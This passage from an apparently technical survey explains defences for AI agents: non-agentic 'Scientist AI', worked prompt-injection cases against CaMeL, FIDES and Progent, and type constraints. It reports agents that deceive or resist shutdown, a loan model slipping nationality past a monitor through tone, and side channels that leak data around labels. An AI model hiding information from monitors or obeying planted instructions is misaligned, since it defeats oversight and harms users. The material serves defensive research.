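A more radical way to remove the incentive is to build a system that doesn't pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, 2025) argues that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves, and suggests building a non-agentic system, called Scientist AI, as a foundation for further progress. Scientist AI would help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and could act as a guardrail on agents that other developers build.

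A system with no goals has no reason to cheat, hide its reasoning or resist being switched off, so the proposal would remove far more than multi-step reward hacking. However, the experiments that Bengio and co-authors cite involve agents that misbehaved, so they are evidence of the problem but don't test the proposed solution.

The absence of goals would also be hard to verify. A compiler can check that a program has no unsafe blocks, but there is no similar check that a trained network has no goals. People can also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would have to judge whether other systems' actions are harmful, so it would face the same problem of defining harm as other filters.

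### Whether security thinking suits training

The methods in this section rest on an assumption from security, that any flaw that exists will be found. The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope objects that a training process is not an adversary. An attacker studies a defence and chooses inputs to make it fail, whereas training adjusts weights to increase a number and does not try to defeat the developers' safeguards. On this view, a proof that some hack exists is little evidence that training will find it.

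An accident in the loan experiment partly supports him. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed a sign by mistake and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality openly, but it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before this training began, and that this shaped what it learned. A model cleverly working against the monitor would have mentioned nationality openly to get the reward. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, though the models of that time were far less capable.

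However, a search can find a flaw without intent. The loan model received a higher reward for decisions that depended on nationality, and training found a way to pass the information along without the monitor catching it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. The bacteria that survive are resistant, even though they didn't plan to be. Similarly, penalizing a model whenever a scanner catches malicious code may teach it to disguise the code. More powerful training searches more thoroughly, so the objection probably weakens as models improve.

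Pope's distinction still matters for the choice of defence. Developers can't change what an attacker wants, but they can change what training rewards, as MONA does. No comparable method exists for people who download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. They are adversaries in the ordinary sense, and O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps are best read as a measure of how much work these adversaries must do because the knowledge is missing.

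## Rules enforced around the network

Ordinary code turns a language model's output into text and carries out any action the text specifies, such as sending an email. Programmers can put rules in that code and prove that the rules hold, even if the network is completely unreliable. This works for failures that code can recognize in the network's output, such as a badly formed answer or a payment to an unapproved account.

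### Output that cannot break its format

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the program excludes any token that would make a valid output impossible and picks from the rest. Some companies that sell access to models use this method to guarantee that replies match a format the customer specifies.

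Early versions enforced only grammar. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that about 94% of the errors that stopped models' code from compiling were type errors, such as giving a number to a function that needs text. They therefore extended the method to types in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In one of their examples, Meta's model CodeLlama is writing a function that checks whether a text is a whole number:

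```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` needs text as its first input, but `num` is a number. The table shows one decoding step with invented probabilities, treating each continuation as a single token.

| Continuation | Probability | Can the program still pass the type checker? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
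| `, 10)` | 0.70 | No, it gives `parseInt` a number | 0 |
| `.toString()` | 0.20 | Yes, it turns the number into text | 0.80 |
| `ber` | 0.05 | No, there is no variable called `number` | 0 |
| `.toFixed()` | 0.05 | Yes, it also produces text | 0.20 |

CodeLlama generated `, 10)`, which does not compile, but with the constraint it generated `.toString()`. A normal compiler can't enforce this constraint because it can check only finished programs, so Mündler and colleagues wrote a checker that searches for a sequence of operations leading from the type the program has so far to the type it needs.

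The guarantee follows by induction over tokens, much like progress and preservation for a running program. The empty program can be extended to a valid one, and each accepted token preserves that property. An acceptable token always exists because the vocabulary includes single characters. The model may stop only when the program is complete, so every program it finishes passes the type checker, whatever the weights and the prompt. The guarantee assumes that the checker is correct, and the checker covers a large part of TypeScript but not all of it.

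Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with up to 34 billion weights on two sets of short exercises. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the type constraint reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on one set and 56.0% on the other. Enforcing only the grammar, even perfectly, would have reduced it by 9.0% and 4.8%. Many of the remaining failures were programs that the models never finished writing. In one, the checker stopped CodeLlama from using a `sort` operation that numbers don't have, so the model used `.toString()` and then kept adding operations until it reached the length limit. The constraint also made the models about 39% slower on one set and 52% slower on the other.

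The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. CodeLlama, for example, went from 41.0% to 43.4% on the first set. In another exercise, a model wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor, but the function returned nothing for some inputs. The checker forced the model to add a statement, and the model added `return 1`. The checker would also have accepted `return 7`. Similarly, a payment order can be valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and still name a thief's account.

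### Fixing the plan before reading the data

An agent acts by writing tool calls, such as `email.write(text, address)`, which ordinary code then carries out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends designing agents so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action. One way is to have the model write the whole plan as a program before it reads anything untrusted, as Google's CaMeL does. CaMeL's designers include Carlini and Kern, and Kern's team built the typed query strings that prevent SQL injection at Google.

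In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. A model that has seen the request, but not the calendar, writes this program:

```
x = calendar.read(today)
y = LLM("format this data", x)
email.write(y, "john.doe@company.com")
```

Suppose an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program one line at a time:

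1. It reads the calendar into `x` and labels the value with its source and the people who may see it. The model that wrote the program never sees `x`.
2. It gives `x` to a second model that has no tools. This model may obey the planted order, but it can only return text. The text goes into `y`, which inherits the labels of `x`.
3. Before sending the email, it checks the labels against a policy. The address came from the user, and if the policy lets John see the calendar, the email goes out.

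No line of the program forwards the inbox, so the planted instruction can't make the agent forward it. As with a parameterized query, the command is complete before the data arrives. The attacker can still change the body of the email, because the body is supposed to depend on the calendar.

The labels matter more when untrusted text supplies an address. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the schedule to the address in Bob's latest email. The second model has to find that address, and a planted sentence could make it return Eve's. The program is the same, but the address is now labeled as coming from an email. If the policy accepts only addresses from the user, the interpreter can stop and ask for approval.

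Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, but the seven-point drop in tasks solved is small for a guarantee of this kind.

CaMeL's designers also found ways to leak information around the labels through side channels, in which an attacker learns a secret from how a program behaves without receiving the secret itself. For example, a program that loads a web page once for every unread message reveals the number of messages to the page's owner. An attacker may also be able to cause an error that occurs only if a private value has a certain property, and then learn about the value from whether the program's next visible action takes place. The designers demonstrated one leak through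 indirect dependence and one through errors, both of which labels miss if they track only the copying of data.

### Labels and narrow types

An agent can't plan every task completely in advance. If a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar, the next step depends on what the emails contain. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks with FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets its planning model work step by step but keeps untrusted text in variables the model can pass on without reading. If the model reads one, FIDES marks the conversation as untrusted and blocks important actions from then on.

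For the meeting request, a second model without tools reads the emails, and constrained decoding forces it to answer yes or no. The planning model sees only that answer. It then has the second model put the meeting's details into another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but can't use it to give the planning model an instruction, because the answer is only one bit.

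No injection in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, FIDES solved 59.0% of office tasks and 52.5% of banking tasks, while the unprotected agent solved 75.0% and 98.8%. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attackers could write to. Real developers don't have a list of such fields, and according to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version treats unlabelled data as trusted.

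Yes-or-no answers are one case of a more general method. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which the model that reads untrusted text can send the acting model only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The paper's shopping agent never reads product reviews. A separate model gives each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is, and the agent receives the median of each score. Each review therefore becomes one of 121 possible pairs. The limited range matters because a program can encode any text as a large enough number.

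| Agent | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The first two agents lost nothing because a score or a time slot contains nearly everything they need from the untrusted text. A bug report is harder to reduce to types. The bug-fixing agent received file numbers, line numbers and a category from a fixed list, but not the explanation that a programmer would read first. Jacob and colleagues also needed a lot of trial and error to find a workable set of fields. Their method doesn't stop false data of the right type. A dishonest reviewer can still earn a 10 by praising a bad product, and a false bug report can send the agent to the wrong file.

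### Rules for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild their agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead places a checker between an existing agent and its tools. The checker follows rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, and it blocks every other call.

In their example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" requests. A language model writes the first policy from this request, and it allows only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to grow. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

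A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A logic solver checks exactly whether a policy update would allow any new call, and any update that would do so needs approval. If one of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider, the checker blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. Even if the message fools the model that writes the policy, the solver detects that the resulting update would add a permission.

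On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. These figures mostly measure how well GPT-4o writes policies, not Progent's guarantee, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves every request. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission on AgentDojo, attack success fell to 0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

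### Fixed attacks and one re-test

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues point out that earlier defences were tested the same way before Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve of them. The comparison is partly unfair to the new systems, because clever wording cannot defeat a check that never reads it. But adaptive attackers can target other parts, such as a model that writes the policy or a label that a developer forgot.

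Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent's policy-writing model. Their text described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorized, so that the model would add a rule allowing it. They used the 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as both the agent and the policy writer, and they let policies grow without review. The table shows average attack success over three runs.

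| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did no better on average than the standard one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues tested one small model and one attack template, with eight user tasks in each setting. The adapted attack's gentler wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the 2.6% may reflect a weaker attack as much as the defence. The office tasks contribute only zeros to the three averages, which would be about 39%, 6% and 4% without them. The study has not been peer reviewed, and its authors' company builds defences of this type. Under the standard attack, the agent solved only 27.1% of its tasks with Progent, compared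 with 45.2% without it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Testers can also check a rule without having to fool the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the model, so its software inserts the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call. This is a better test of a rule because the result doesn't depend on how easily the model is fooled, although it covers only the harmful calls that the benchmark lists.

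### What the rules exclude and what they leave

If the checker and labels are correct, untrusted text cannot make an agent take an action that the policy forbids, however the text is worded and whatever the model's weights are. This eliminates a class of vulnerabilities in the same sense that parameterized queries do. Unlike training methods that try to separate instructions from data inside the model, the checker doesn't require the model to recognize an attack.

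The class doesn't include text that misleads people. An injected document can still make an agent write a false summary or give bad advice, and CaMeL's goals exclude such attacks. The class doesn't include most jailbreaks either, because CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all trust the user's request, and in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. A simpler design can protect against users too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer service bot that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a link to the last order, and never writes its own replies.

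An agent can also do harm with the actions it is allowed to take. If the policy lets it pay invoices of up to $500, a false invoice for $480 passes the check. An access check can stop a website visitor from opening someone else's order by changing the order number from 7 to 8, because the database records who owns each order. To catch the false invoice, somebody has to find out whether the company received the goods.

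Finally, the guarantee is only as good as the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists mistakes in handwritten rules among Progent's main weaknesses. Asking the user to approve risky actions moves the decision to someone who may be tired or in a hurry. Most of the attacks that got past Progent on ASB used harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without already knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote that knowledge into the rules by hand, attack success on ASB fell to 0%.
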